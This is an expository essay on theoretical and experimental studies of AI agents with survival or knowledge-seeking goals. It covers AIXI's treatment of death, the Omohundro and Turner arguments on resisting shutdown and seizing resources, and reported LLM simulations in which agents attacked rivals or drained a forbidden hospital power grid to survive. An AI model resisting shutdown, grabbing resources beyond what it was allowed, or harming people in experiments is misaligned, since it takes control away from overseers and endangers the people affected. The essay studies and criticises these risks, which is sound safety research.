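In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) say that an agent dies when it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions, a definition that doesn't refer to the agent's code. They therefore interpret the missing probability in AIXI's mixture as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that an agent values this kind of death exactly as it would value entering a state where every later reward is 0.

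Adding the same constant to every reward normally does not affect an agent's choices. Here it can, because the value of death stays at 0 while the other rewards change. If rewards cannot be negative, an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that leads to certain death if another action is worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

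The earlier example from Wyeth and Hutter shows the change in numbers. Its safe action yields 1, and its risky action yields 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before that reward arrives. If we add a third action that always ends the interaction and subtract $c$ from every reward, always playing safe is worth $1-c$, always taking the risk is worth $(2-c)/3$, and taking the third action is worth 0.

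| Subtracted from every reward | Always safe | Always risky | Certain death | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 | Safe |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0 | Risky |
| 3 | −2.00 | −0.33 | 0 | Certain death |

The agent switches from the safe action to the risky one at $c=0.5$, when both rewards are still positive. It prefers certain death once $c$ exceeds 2. Designers can prevent both changes by including death as an explicit state whose reward shifts with the others. With $c=3$, the safe action, the risky action and certain death are worth −2, −2.33 and −3, so the agent still chooses the safe action.

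An agent that has to learn about its environment also becomes overconfident that it will survive. Suppose AIXI gives equal weight to two environments that differ only in that one carries a 1 percent risk of death at each step. After it survives 100 steps, its belief in the risky one falls from 50 to 27 percent. After 1,000 steps, it is below 0.01 percent. This happens even if the risky environment is the real one, because the only evidence for the risk would be the agent's death, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, for the actions it actually takes, shrinks to zero. It may still believe that other actions, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

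Ring and Orseau's survival agent can learn more about its own death. If the environment deletes the agent's code and later restores it, the history contains the deletion.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent built to prefer death would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous and would need a relatively safe way to destroy itself. A delusion box can also remove the agent's reason to destroy itself. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the agent can use the box to set its reward to 0 at every step, which makes living worth exactly as much as dying.

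### Experiments with agents told to survive

Researchers have recently given survival goals to real systems, mostly to find out whether such goals lead to harmful behavior. In *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025) used a text adventure with four choices per scene. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the scenes, and a separate copy decided which choices were fatal and how ethical each one was. The agents trying to survive were GPT-4o itself and two small neural networks, one trained by simulated evolution and the other by variational inference, a standard statistical method. The agents played 1,500 training scenes of increasing danger, then 300 test scenes.

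As danger rose, GPT-4o predicted more accurately which choices were survivable (a correlation of −0.60 between danger and error). The network trained by variational inference became less accurate (0.51), and the evolved network's accuracy barely changed. The ethical scores hardly depended on danger for any agent. Their correlations with danger were 0.12 for GPT-4o, 0.07 for the evolved network and 0.03 for the network trained by variational inference, and only GPT-4o's was statistically significant, by a narrow margin.

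Waldner and Miikkulainen conclude that optimizing for survival can lead to misaligned behavior, especially in agents with a poor model of the world, but their evidence is thin. For the network trained by variational inference, exploitative and apathetic choices were weakly associated with survival, but its ethical scores did not fall as danger rose. GPT-4o also had an advantage, because another copy of it had decided who survived.

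*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes a simulation in which four copies of a language model had to survive for 13 turns. Each agent used one unit of power per turn and dropped out when it had none left. It could draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery. It could also take 10 units from a forbidden grid, which it was told supplied hospitals and homes. Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models in 570 runs with scarce, moderate or abundant power. Even when power was scarce, all four agents could survive if each drew 2.5 units from the battery.

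Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never used the grid. Others used it often, and nearly half of the models used it much more under pressure. The agents that behaved ethically survived only half the time, because they hardly ever cooperated. When Mohammadi and Yavari added variables for guilt and satisfaction and described the levels to the agents, the agents used the grid up to 54 percent less.

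A need to survive cannot explain all of this. Some groups tapped the grid up to 36 times in one run, even when power was abundant. Four agents need 52 units in total for 13 turns, and 36 taps supply 360 units. A survival agent that knew the rules would gain nothing from the excess, so these models either misjudged what they needed or were not maximizing survival.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) is a useful comparison because its agents were not told to survive. They were told only that an agent died when its energy ran out, and that it could kill others to take theirs. In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials and two Gemini models from Google in 50 percent, while neither Claude model attacked. These percentages are multiples of one sixth, which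 suggests only six trials per model.

Adding a sentence that told the agent it was a player in a simulation game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate from 83 to 17 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate stayed at 50 percent. Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. It could equally mean that the model was continuing whatever story the instructions suggested.

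They also told agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but only 33 percent of the time when the path crossed lethal poison. Three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4, complied every time even when the path was poisoned. Refusal is weak evidence of a survival instinct here, because an agent that expected to die on the way would also expect to fail at the task.

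In some simulations, an agent's survival depends on what happens to others. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a world of six language-model agents in which the one that has contributed least drops out every ten turns, leaving at most two after 40 turns. Sabotaging a rival can help an agent survive as much as working harder. Ring and Orseau's definition of a survival agent doesn't include such competition, but a survival agent in this world would have the same reason to sabotage its rivals.

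None of these experiments tests the formal survival agent. In them, "survival" means keeping an energy score above zero or avoiding a fatal choice in a story, and losing does not alter the model's code. Any goal the language models have comes from a few sentences of instructions, and they do not calculate the best plan. A formal survival agent would respond to the word "game" only if the word changed what it expected to happen to its code. It would take from the hospitals if and only if doing so made its code even slightly more likely to last.

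## Whether wanting knowledge leads to gathering resources

A knowledge-seeking agent protects itself when doing so helps it learn. For the same reason, it might collect telescopes, computers and electricity, even if people needed them for something else. Self-protection and resource gathering would then be instrumental drives, which an agent has because they serve its goal.

### Omohundro's argument

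The argument that such drives are nearly universal goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which describes them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games. The robot can't win if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, if necessary by killing them. More computing power would improve its search for moves, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It benefits from getting these resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. The robot isn't hostile to people, but its utility function gives no weight to harming them.

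Omohundro expects such systems to acquire information too, through trade, spying, break-ins or better sensors. For the chess robot, information is one more means of winning. A knowledge-seeking agent values information itself, so the argument applies to it only if other resources help it get information. The argument needs three premises: more resources yield more information, shutdown ends learning, and the utility function gives no weight to harm to others.

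The premise about resources is plausible for instruments, energy and time, but computing power is different because an ideal knowledge-seeking agent already has an unlimited supply and has worked out what each of its hypotheses predicts. Another computer would help it only as something to observe or as a way to control instruments. A real machine could use the computer to learn more from the same data and plan better experiments. The drive to acquire computing power therefore appears only when the agent's own computing power is limited.

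The premise about shutdown holds for most versions of the agent. Orseau pointed out in the interview with Muehlhauser that even an agent whose program is perfectly safe can foresee a kind of death, such as an anvil destroying its sensors and limbs so that it can no longer observe or do anything. According to Orseau and colleagues, the KL agent avoids inescapable traps, and this state is one of them. The agent can avoid only the traps it recognizes, but an off switch is easy to recognize.

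The exception is Leike and Hutter's normalized agent, which ignores the risk that its percepts will stop. It has a reason to prevent shutdown only if shutdown would produce an endless series of blank percepts rather than end them.

The premise about costs to others follows from the definitions. The KL agent's utility depends only on its beliefs about its environment. If it diverts a town's electricity to its laboratory, the blackout matters to it only through its effect on what the agent can learn. It might leave the town alone because the residents could retaliate or because it wanted to study them, but both reasons would disappear if circumstances changed. (Its experiments may do harm too, which is a separate problem discussed below.)

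### Twenty steps with an instrument

Suppose an agent values every bit of information it learns over the next 20 steps equally. It can watch its surroundings passively and gain 0.1 bits per step, or 2 bits in all. Or it can spend 5 steps building an instrument, learning nothing during that time, and then gain 1 bit per step for the remaining 15. The agent builds the instrument because it gains 15 bits that way instead of 2.

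The agent would make the attempt even if it might be destroyed before learning anything, as long as the probability of destruction was below 87 percent, because 13 percent of 15 bits is about 2 bits.

Gathering resources also strengthens the agent's reason to resist shutdown. Suppose people plan to switch the agent off after step 10. A passive agent would lose 1 bit, but an agent with the instrument would lose 10.

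One instrument may not be enough. If each costs 5 steps and adds 1 bit per step once building is finished, an agent that builds $n$ of them during $H$ steps learns

$$n(H-5n)$$

bits. The best number is $H/10$. With 20 steps, the agent builds two instruments and learns 20 bits. With 100 steps, it builds ten and learns 500 bits, and with 1,000 steps, it builds a hundred. It always spends half its time building, so the further ahead it looks, the more it collects.

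Now suppose there are only 3 bits to learn, which is the entropy of a prior with eight equally likely hypotheses.

| Plan over 20 steps | No limit | At most 3 bits to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Watch passively | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Build one instrument | 15 bits | 3 bits |
| Build two instruments | 20 bits | 3 bits |

When there is only so much to learn, the advantage of the first instrument falls from 13 bits to 1, and the agent would accept at most a 33 percent risk of destruction to get it. The agent has no incentive to build a second instrument, because one is enough to learn everything by step 8. After that, it has no reason to keep the instrument or resist shutdown. The limit therefore does more to discourage the agent from accumulating resources than from acquiring the first instrument.

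### When the incentive is weak

A short horizon is one of several conditions that can weaken or remove this incentive. With 5 steps left, the agent would finish the instrument too late to use it, so it watches instead and gains 0.5 bits. With 6 steps left, building yields 1 bit and watching yields 0.6, so it builds. An agent that has no final step but discounts future information by a constant factor per step builds the first instrument if that factor is above about 0.63.

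Leike and Hutter define knowledge-seeking agents with a finite lifetime, but allow its end to depend on the current step. If the end is fixed, the agent eventually has too little time left to build anything, but this never happens if the end always lies 20 steps ahead. A short horizon also makes the agent neglect longer experiments, such as any six-step experiment when it looks only five steps ahead.

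Having a limited amount to learn removes the incentive to gather resources only if the agent is also patient. With 3 bits to learn and at least 30 steps, the agent can learn everything by passive watching that it could with the instrument, so if it weights all steps equally, it has no preference between them. But if it multiplies the weight by 0.9 at each step, the instrument is worth 1.60 and watching 0.96, because the instrument provides the same knowledge sooner.

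A real agent also probably wouldn't run out of things to learn. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider agents that are part of their environment, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid world that can simulate any computer. The environment always has more capacity than an agent inside it. They propose that such an agent should maximize "interactivity", which is high when its future behavior is complex but predictable from its past experience. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that its interactivity falls if it stops learning.

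An agent that seeks interactivity would have a reason to want more memory, although experiments suggest that more memory doesn't always help. Deep linear networks sustained more interactivity as their capacity increased, while the more common nonlinear networks struggled to sustain it. Interactivity also differs from information gain. These agents created new things to learn by changing their own behavior, so apart from memory they might need little from the outside world.

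In some environments, an agent can learn using few resources. The simulated agents that Aslanides and colleagues placed in a maze could learn its layout by walking around. In the 20-step example, watching would be the best plan if it yielded more than 1 bit per step. But an agent that starts with questions that take few resources to answer will eventually answer them. If the remaining questions require particle accelerators and space probes, it will need more resources as it learns.

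### Control is different from knowledge

Some researchers think curiosity leads to power more directly than this, through a quantity called empowerment. Empowerment measures how many distinguishable futures an agent can bring about by its own actions. It is a form of mutual information, which is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Writing $A$ for the agent's actions and $E$ for the percepts that follow,

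$$\text{empowerment}=\max_{p(A)} I(A;E).$$

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of different percepts the agent can bring about.

Expected information gain is also a form of mutual information. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) defines the goal of a knowledge-seeking agent in this way, as what future percepts reveal about the unknown environment $\Theta$ when the agent takes the actions $a$:

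$$\text{expected information gain}=I(\Theta;E\mid a).$$

Empowerment measures how strongly percepts depend on the agent's actions, while information gain measures how strongly they depend on what the agent doesn't know.

Suppose an agent sits in a control room with 16 buttons. Each button puts a different picture on a screen, and the agent already knows which. Its empowerment is $\log_2 16$, or 4 bits, but it has nothing to learn. Now suppose the agent is instead at a fixed telescope pointed at an unknown patch of sky. It has 16 equally likely hypotheses, each predicting a different picture, and nothing it does affects what it will see. One look provides 4 bits of information, but the agent's empowerment is zero.

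An agent that maximizes empowerment chooses the control room, while a knowledge-seeking agent chooses the telescope. The empowerment-maximizing agent has a reason to keep the control room permanently, because using it doesn't reduce the agent's control, but the knowledge-seeking agent has no use for the telescope after one look.

Control can still help an agent learn. If the telescope had a motor, the agent could point it at other parts of the sky. If the control room powered the telescope, the agent would want both the telescope and the room. It would value the room only until it had finished studying the sky, but that might take a very long time if much of the sky was left to study.

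### From Self-AIXI to empowerment

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that a universal agent seeks power for its own sake as well as to secure future reward. They say this follows directly from the agent's curiosity, and warn that the danger extends to an AI scientist "pursuing scientific truth purely out of intellectual curiosity". Their argument is mathematical, and they did no experiments.

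They start from Self-AIXI, a design that Elliot Catt and colleagues published in 2023. Instead of searching through all possible futures as AIXI does, Self-AIXI predicts what it will do. It considers many policies, or ways of choosing actions, and combines them into a weighted average $\zeta$. It then estimates the value $Q(h,a)$ of taking action $a$ after history $h$, assuming that it will later behave as $\zeta$ predicts. In Hayashi and Takahashi's version, it picks the action that maximizes

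$$Q(h,a)-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. The average of this logarithm over the optimal policy's actions is the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\zeta)$. It measures how far the agent's predicted behavior is from optimal behavior. Hayashi and Takahashi describe the term as an established part of Self-AIXI, but it is their own addition, since setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the original agent.

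The next step connects this term to empowerment. Empowerment is hard to calculate exactly, so researchers often use an approximation called variational empowerment. It relies on a model that looks at an outcome and guesses which actions produced it. A perfect model gives the true empowerment, and a worse one gives a lower number. Hayashi and Takahashi equate the perfect model with the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and the approximate one with $\zeta$. Over $k$ steps, this gives

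$$\text{variational empowerment}=\text{empowerment}-\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i).$$

As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the divergence between them shrinks to zero. Variational empowerment then reaches its maximum, and Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that a universal agent maximizes empowerment.

This doesn't follow, because removing the divergence makes the approximation exact without increasing the empowerment. Suppose an agent is in a cell where it can bring about only two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If the divergence is 0.4 bits, its variational empowerment is 0.6 bits. Learning raises this to 1 bit, but the agent is still in the cell. It would have 4 bits of empowerment in a hall with 16 exits, but nothing in the derivation gives it a reason to go there.

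Equating the models with policies is also questionable. The model in variational empowerment maps an outcome back to the actions that caused it, whereas a policy maps a situation to the next action. Empowerment is also calculated over every way of choosing actions, while the optimal policy depends on the rewards. If the optimal policy in the control room is always to press button 3, the action and the picture never vary, so they share no information, even though the agent's empowerment there is 4 bits.

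Even if the derivation worked for reward-seeking agents, it would not give knowledge-seeking agents a separate desire for control. If $Q$ measured information gain instead of reward, the extra term would draw the agent toward the best policy for gaining knowledge, and the agent would seek control only if that policy involved doing so.

Hayashi and Takahashi give the example of an agent choosing between two regions. The first offers many possible actions and partial knowledge, and the second offers fewer actions and less information. An empowerment-seeking agent prefers the first. However, the regions differ in both control and information, so the example cannot show that curiosity alone favors control. The choice between the control room and the telescope separates control from information, and there curiosity favors the telescope. An AI scientist might still seize laboratories, but it would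 do so because it needed them to learn, which is Omohundro's reason.

### Theorems about power-seeking

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of Omohundro's argument into theorems. Their agent moves among a finite number of states. It always knows which state it is in and how its actions will affect it, and each state has a fixed reward. They define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, across many possible reward functions $R$:

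$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the best achievable value, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step it is delayed. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2. If the agent can instead choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

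Turner and colleagues prove that "most" reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. They take any reward function and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way. If the agent could settle in at least one state other than shutdown, then for at least half of these reassignments it can maximize its long-run average reward by avoiding shutdown.

A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the share to at least three-quarters in a small example. The agent can settle in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, a state other than shutdown will have it three times out of four.

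Information gain fits these theorems poorly because it depends on the agent's beliefs. The first look at a star may yield 1 bit and the second none, although the star hasn't changed. One could treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state, but then most ways of reassigning the rewards would no longer describe a knowledge-seeking agent. Some would reward the agent for seeing something it had fully predicted, for example. A result that holds for most reassignments therefore might not hold for information gain.

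The focus on long-run averages is also a problem because a KL agent learns less and less per step, so its average information gain over an unlimited future is zero whatever it does. By that standard, it would lose nothing if people switched it off today. The theorems also assume an agent that already knows how its world works, which leaves a knowledge-seeking agent nothing to learn. Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks involve incomplete observations, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

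The KL agent's expected information gain is never negative, and after shutdown it is zero, so staying on is at least as good as shutdown, and better if the agent can still learn anything within its horizon. This holds for every KL agent, which makes the argument simpler than one that counts reward functions. The argument doesn't extend to resources, because gathering them takes time that the agent could have spent learning.

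Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a more general objection to counting reward functions. An agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do under most rearrangements of those values is little evidence of how it will behave. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there. If the similarity of the states prevents this result, then the number of states is a poor guide to behavior. A knowledge-seeking agent supports Thorstad's point, because it would avoid Dreamland however many states it had, unless there was something to learn about them.

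*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a framework that suits knowledge-seeking agents better. The agent makes a finite series of choices and can have any utility function over the final outcomes, and an outcome could include everything the agent has observed. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over these outcomes. Tarsney proves that if an option widens this range in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes, including one that values information gain, will prefer that option and accept at least a small risk to get it.

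Tarsney acknowledges that real options are rarely so easy to compare. In the 20-step example, an agent that spends five steps building can no longer watch for all 20. Each plan offers something the other lacks, so neither gives strictly more power in this sense, and predicting which the agent will choose requires calculating the expected information. Tarsney thinks predictions become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that controlled every observatory and laboratory could make almost any observation it could have made without them, and many more.

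Thorstad also argues that an agent can find power useful without pursuing it by every available means. Most people could use more money, but they wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. A pure knowledge-seeking agent has only one goal, so it would rob the bank whenever it expected to gain more information from having the money than it would lose by committing the robbery.

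## Whether wanting knowledge leads to destructive experiments

Some experiments destroy the thing being studied. A knowledge-seeking agent that runs them could ruin itself, destroy evidence it would have learned more from later, or destroy things that people value but it does not need. Its goal gives it some reason to avoid the first two, but no reason to protect something just because people value it.

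### Traps the agent recognizes

Orseau and colleagues show that the KL agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Suppose the agent is sure that a door leads to a sealed, featureless room. Every environment it considers plausible would produce the same blank percepts inside, so the agent expects to learn nothing there. It will stay out if it can learn even 0.1 bits elsewhere.

Whether a place is a trap depends on the agent's goal. A cell that gives a constant reward of 1 is the best possible place for AIXI, but a trap for the KL agent. The KL agent might climb into a pit that deducts 5 points per step to read inscriptions on the walls, even though the pit is a trap for AIXI.

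Being in a trap has zero value to the KL agent, not negative value, so the agent will enter a trap if it expects to learn more by doing so. For example, if it could learn 5 more bits within its horizon by staying on the rim of a volcano, or 6 bits by descending into the crater before the heat destroys its sensors, it would descend.

The agent can also risk ruining itself for the chance to learn more. Suppose a one-way door leads either to the sealed room or to a hall with 20 bits to learn, and the agent thinks these equally likely. Finding out where the door leads is worth 1 bit, and the agent has a 50 percent chance of getting the other 20. The expected total is 11 bits, compared with 5 if it stays outside, so it goes in, even though half the time it will end up in the sealed room, where it can learn nothing more.

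### Why trying everything is fatal

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem that seems to contradict this. If a reward-seeking agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those with traps, then with probability 1 it ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

The theorem assumes that the agent's true environment has no "heaven", meaning no way of acting that leads to nearly maximal reward forever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward occasionally. A working delusion box would violate this assumption, because a reward-seeking agent could use it to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. But the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated even where a heaven exists.

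The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose an agent passes the same cliff every day. It has jumped off seven times and survived, and it never jumps again. Now imagine a second computable environment that has produced the same percepts so far, but in which an eighth jump leads to a reward of 1 forever. Since the agent never makes the eighth jump, it would see the same things there and behave the same way.

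The real environment has no heaven, so the agent's value there stays below 1, say at most 0.9. In the second environment, jumping is worth 1, so the agent falls at least 0.1 short of the best possible value every time it passes the cliff. That contradicts the guarantee that it becomes optimal in every computable environment. It must therefore jump an eighth time, and by the same argument a ninth, and so on forever.

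The argument works for any computable plan of any fixed length, in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these plans has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, then

$$P(\text{the agent survives } n \text{ separate attempts})\le(1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. With a risk of 1 percent per attempt, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000.

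The agent can avoid destroying itself only if opportunities to do so stop arising, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. Being unable to destroy itself doesn't limit a chess program, but a person with no access to anything dangerous can do very little. Cohen and colleagues point out that even a pen is dangerous enough to be a concern in a mental hospital.

The theorem covers any event that can be defined in terms of the agent's complete history of actions and percepts, not just the agent's own destruction. Either the event happens or the agent loses the ability to cause it. Such an event could be burning the only copy of a manuscript or flooding a town.

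Researchers already knew that agents fall into traps if they are designed to do nearly as well as was possible from the start. Asymptotic optimality demands much less because it ignores past mistakes, but Cohen and colleagues show that it also leads agents into traps.

One researcher recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle the question.

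### Whether the KL agent escapes

The two results are compatible. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to agents guaranteed to get nearly optimal reward, and the KL agent ignores reward. Orseau and colleagues also describe what the agent prefers given its present beliefs, while the theorem describes what happens over an unlimited future. An agent could avoid every trap it recognizes while it has something better to do, and still enter one later.

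The definitions suggest that a KL agent with a universal prior would eventually jump off a cliff, because it can never become completely certain that the fall is deadly. Suppose it assigns a probability of $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion, to the hypothesis that jumping would let it fly and learn another 1,000 bits. The expected gain from jumping is then about a millionth of a bit, so the agent will not jump while it can learn more than that elsewhere.

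But the agent can learn only a finite amount from any particular environment, so the expected gain from its safe experiments shrinks toward zero. Once those experiments offer less than a millionth of a bit within its horizon, jumping is the best experiment left. The agent could drop stones off the cliff first, which would make flying less likely under most of its hypotheses. But it could never exclude the possibility that its own jump would end differently, just as seeing any number of green emeralds doesn't exclude the hypothesis that they will turn blue next week. The agent therefore postpones its most dangerous experiments but does not rule them out. In a complicated world, the delay could be extremely long.

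The agent delays only if there is something else to learn. In the earlier example of two levers, AIXI eventually stops pulling the one that has never given a reward. For a similar case, Cohen and colleagues calculate that a reward-seeking agent that discounts by 0.9 per step gains by trying the uncertain action once at the start, but would lose by trying again after a failed attempt at step 100.

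A KL agent would keep trying the uncertain action even if each attempt carried a large risk of destroying it, because no other action can teach it anything and so it has nothing to lose. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risks are too high, but the KL agent would continue however high they were.

The closest experimental evidence comes from agents that seek reward but explore as the KL agent does. BayesExp starts a burst of exploration whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, which gradually falls to zero. Inq, an earlier design by Cohen and colleagues, is similar but chooses at random when to explore. Cohen and colleagues tested both in 10-by-10 mazes where each tile had a 20 percent chance of being a trap that made the agent lose 30 points at every later step. A third agent used Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws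 one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as though it were true.

All three agents knew that any tile might be a trap, but they explored until they fell into one. Over 20 runs, they earned less on average than an agent that left exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were. Knowledge-seeking exploration has therefore ruined agents in practice, at least as measured by reward. The experiment does not test whether the KL agent avoids traps that would end its learning, because a KL agent is indifferent to losing 30 points.

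### Watching or dismantling

A patient agent also tends to postpone experiments that destroy evidence. Suppose an agent finds the only specimen of an unknown living creature. It would learn 0.1 bits per step by watching the creature for 100 steps, and then nothing more. It could instead learn 8 bits at once by taking the creature apart, but then it could no longer watch it. The agent would learn different things from each method, so it could watch for 100 steps and still gain the 8 bits afterward.

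| Plan | Value to a patient agent | Value to an agent that discounts by 0.9 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Watch only | 10 bits | 1.0 |
| Dismantle at once | 8 bits | 8.0 |
| Watch for 100 steps, then dismantle | 18 bits | 1.0 |

The impatient agent dismantles the creature immediately, because waiting one step would reduce the value of its plan from 8 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.3. It destroys 10 bits of evidence to get 8 bits sooner, which is correct by its own standards because it values those 10 bits at only 1.0.

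The patient agent gets all 18 bits by watching the creature for 100 steps before dismantling it, so it treats the creature better only while it is watching.

If watching yields $b$ bits per step, dismantling yields $D$ bits, and the agent multiplies the weight of information by $\gamma$ at each step, then waiting another step is worthwhile when

$$b>(1-\gamma)D.$$

In the example, this means a $\gamma$ above 0.9875. Watching a real creature would probably become less informative gradually, and the agent would spare it only while it expected to learn more from watching than from dismantling it. An agent with a $\gamma$ of 0.99 would dismantle the creature once watching yielded less than 0.08 bits per step, and one with a $\gamma$ of 0.999 would wait until the yield fell below 0.008.

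An agent that weighted every step equally within a moving horizon might postpone the dismantling forever, as it might postpone the clean test described earlier. But a risk of losing the creature has the same effect as discounting, so even this agent would dismantle the creature at once if the creature had a 2 percent chance of escaping at each step. An attempt to rescue the creature could therefore lead the agent to kill it sooner.

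With a second specimen, the agent has no reason to wait. It can dissect one immediately and watch the other, which gives it 18 bits of information. The remaining specimen is then safer than before, because a second dissection would teach the agent much less.

If watching had already revealed everything a dissection could, the agent would be indifferent to whether the creature lived. It might still dismantle the creature for materials, for the reasons given in the previous section.

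An agent with a limited set of hypotheses can also destroy evidence without recognizing it as evidence. Suppose the marks on a clay tablet are meaningless under every hypothesis the agent considers. It would expect to learn nothing from reading the tablet, and might crush it to analyze the clay. A universal agent would not make this mistake, because its hypotheses include every computable meaning the marks could have.

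These conclusions follow from the definition of information gain, but the numbers are invented, and how often an agent would learn more from a real object by leaving it intact is an empirical question. The knowledge-seeking agents that Aslanides and colleagues built could not have shown this behavior, because they could only move around a maze or stand still, and the maze contained nothing to take apart.

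### Would a curious AI keep people because they are interesting?

In 2023, Elon Musk proposed making the AI systems of his new company, xAI, safe by making them curious. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming morality into an AI because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. Scott Alexander quotes these remarks in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the best-known reply to his proposal.

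Musk made a similar argument in an October 2026 interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson. According to a Chinese adaptation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he expects a curious AI to see human civilization as a valuable specimen, with far more to study than a dead universe. He doubts that people could give orders to a system a million times more intelligent. He thinks it would probably treat them as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, setting a boundary and otherwise leaving them alone.

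The argument covers only a choice between people and no people, in which a knowledge-seeking agent might well choose people. But a powerful agent could also choose from all the ways of keeping, changing and testing them. It would let people live as they wish only if that were more informative than every alternative.

Alexander answers that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer to compare it with the other half. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, and then use simulations instead of keeping a society intact. Even if it found human happiness interesting, it would eventually learn what it wanted to know. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally raised colonies of very happy rats, but after seeing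 the result, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

These are thought experiments, but the definition of information gain supports the one about comparing two groups. Suppose people who sleep badly are often ill, and the agent considers it equally likely that lack of sleep causes the illness or that a hidden disease causes both. If both explanations make the same predictions about what the agent will see by watching people, watching yields zero bits. Keeping healthy people awake for a month would yield 1 bit if the first explanation predicts that they will become ill and the second predicts that they will stay well. A human researcher might decide that the answer was not worth the harm, but the agent's utility function does not include the harm.

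An agent's interest in large samples does not protect individuals either. When an agent estimates a single average, such as how quickly people react to a sound, each doubling of the sample adds only about half a bit of information, so going from one million people to eight billion would add about 6.5 bits. The agent would have more reason to keep everyone alive if it wanted to know each person's life in detail, but it might learn that from a brain scan that killed the person.

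Alexander also doubts that anyone could build a maximally curious AI. Training rewards behavior that looks curious, and several different goals could produce that behavior. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might explore enthusiastically at first, then destroy the solar system because the positions would be easy to know if it were empty. An AI that valued complexity might replace people with random noise.

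The KL agent's utility function excludes both outcomes. The agent learns nothing from noise once it recognizes the noise as random, and emptying the solar system would make its percepts predictable without revealing anything about which environment it was in. However, a precise definition does not help if training cannot reliably produce an AI with that goal. The definition also does not answer Alexander's other objections, since the KL agent could still dissect people, experiment on them or lose interest in them.

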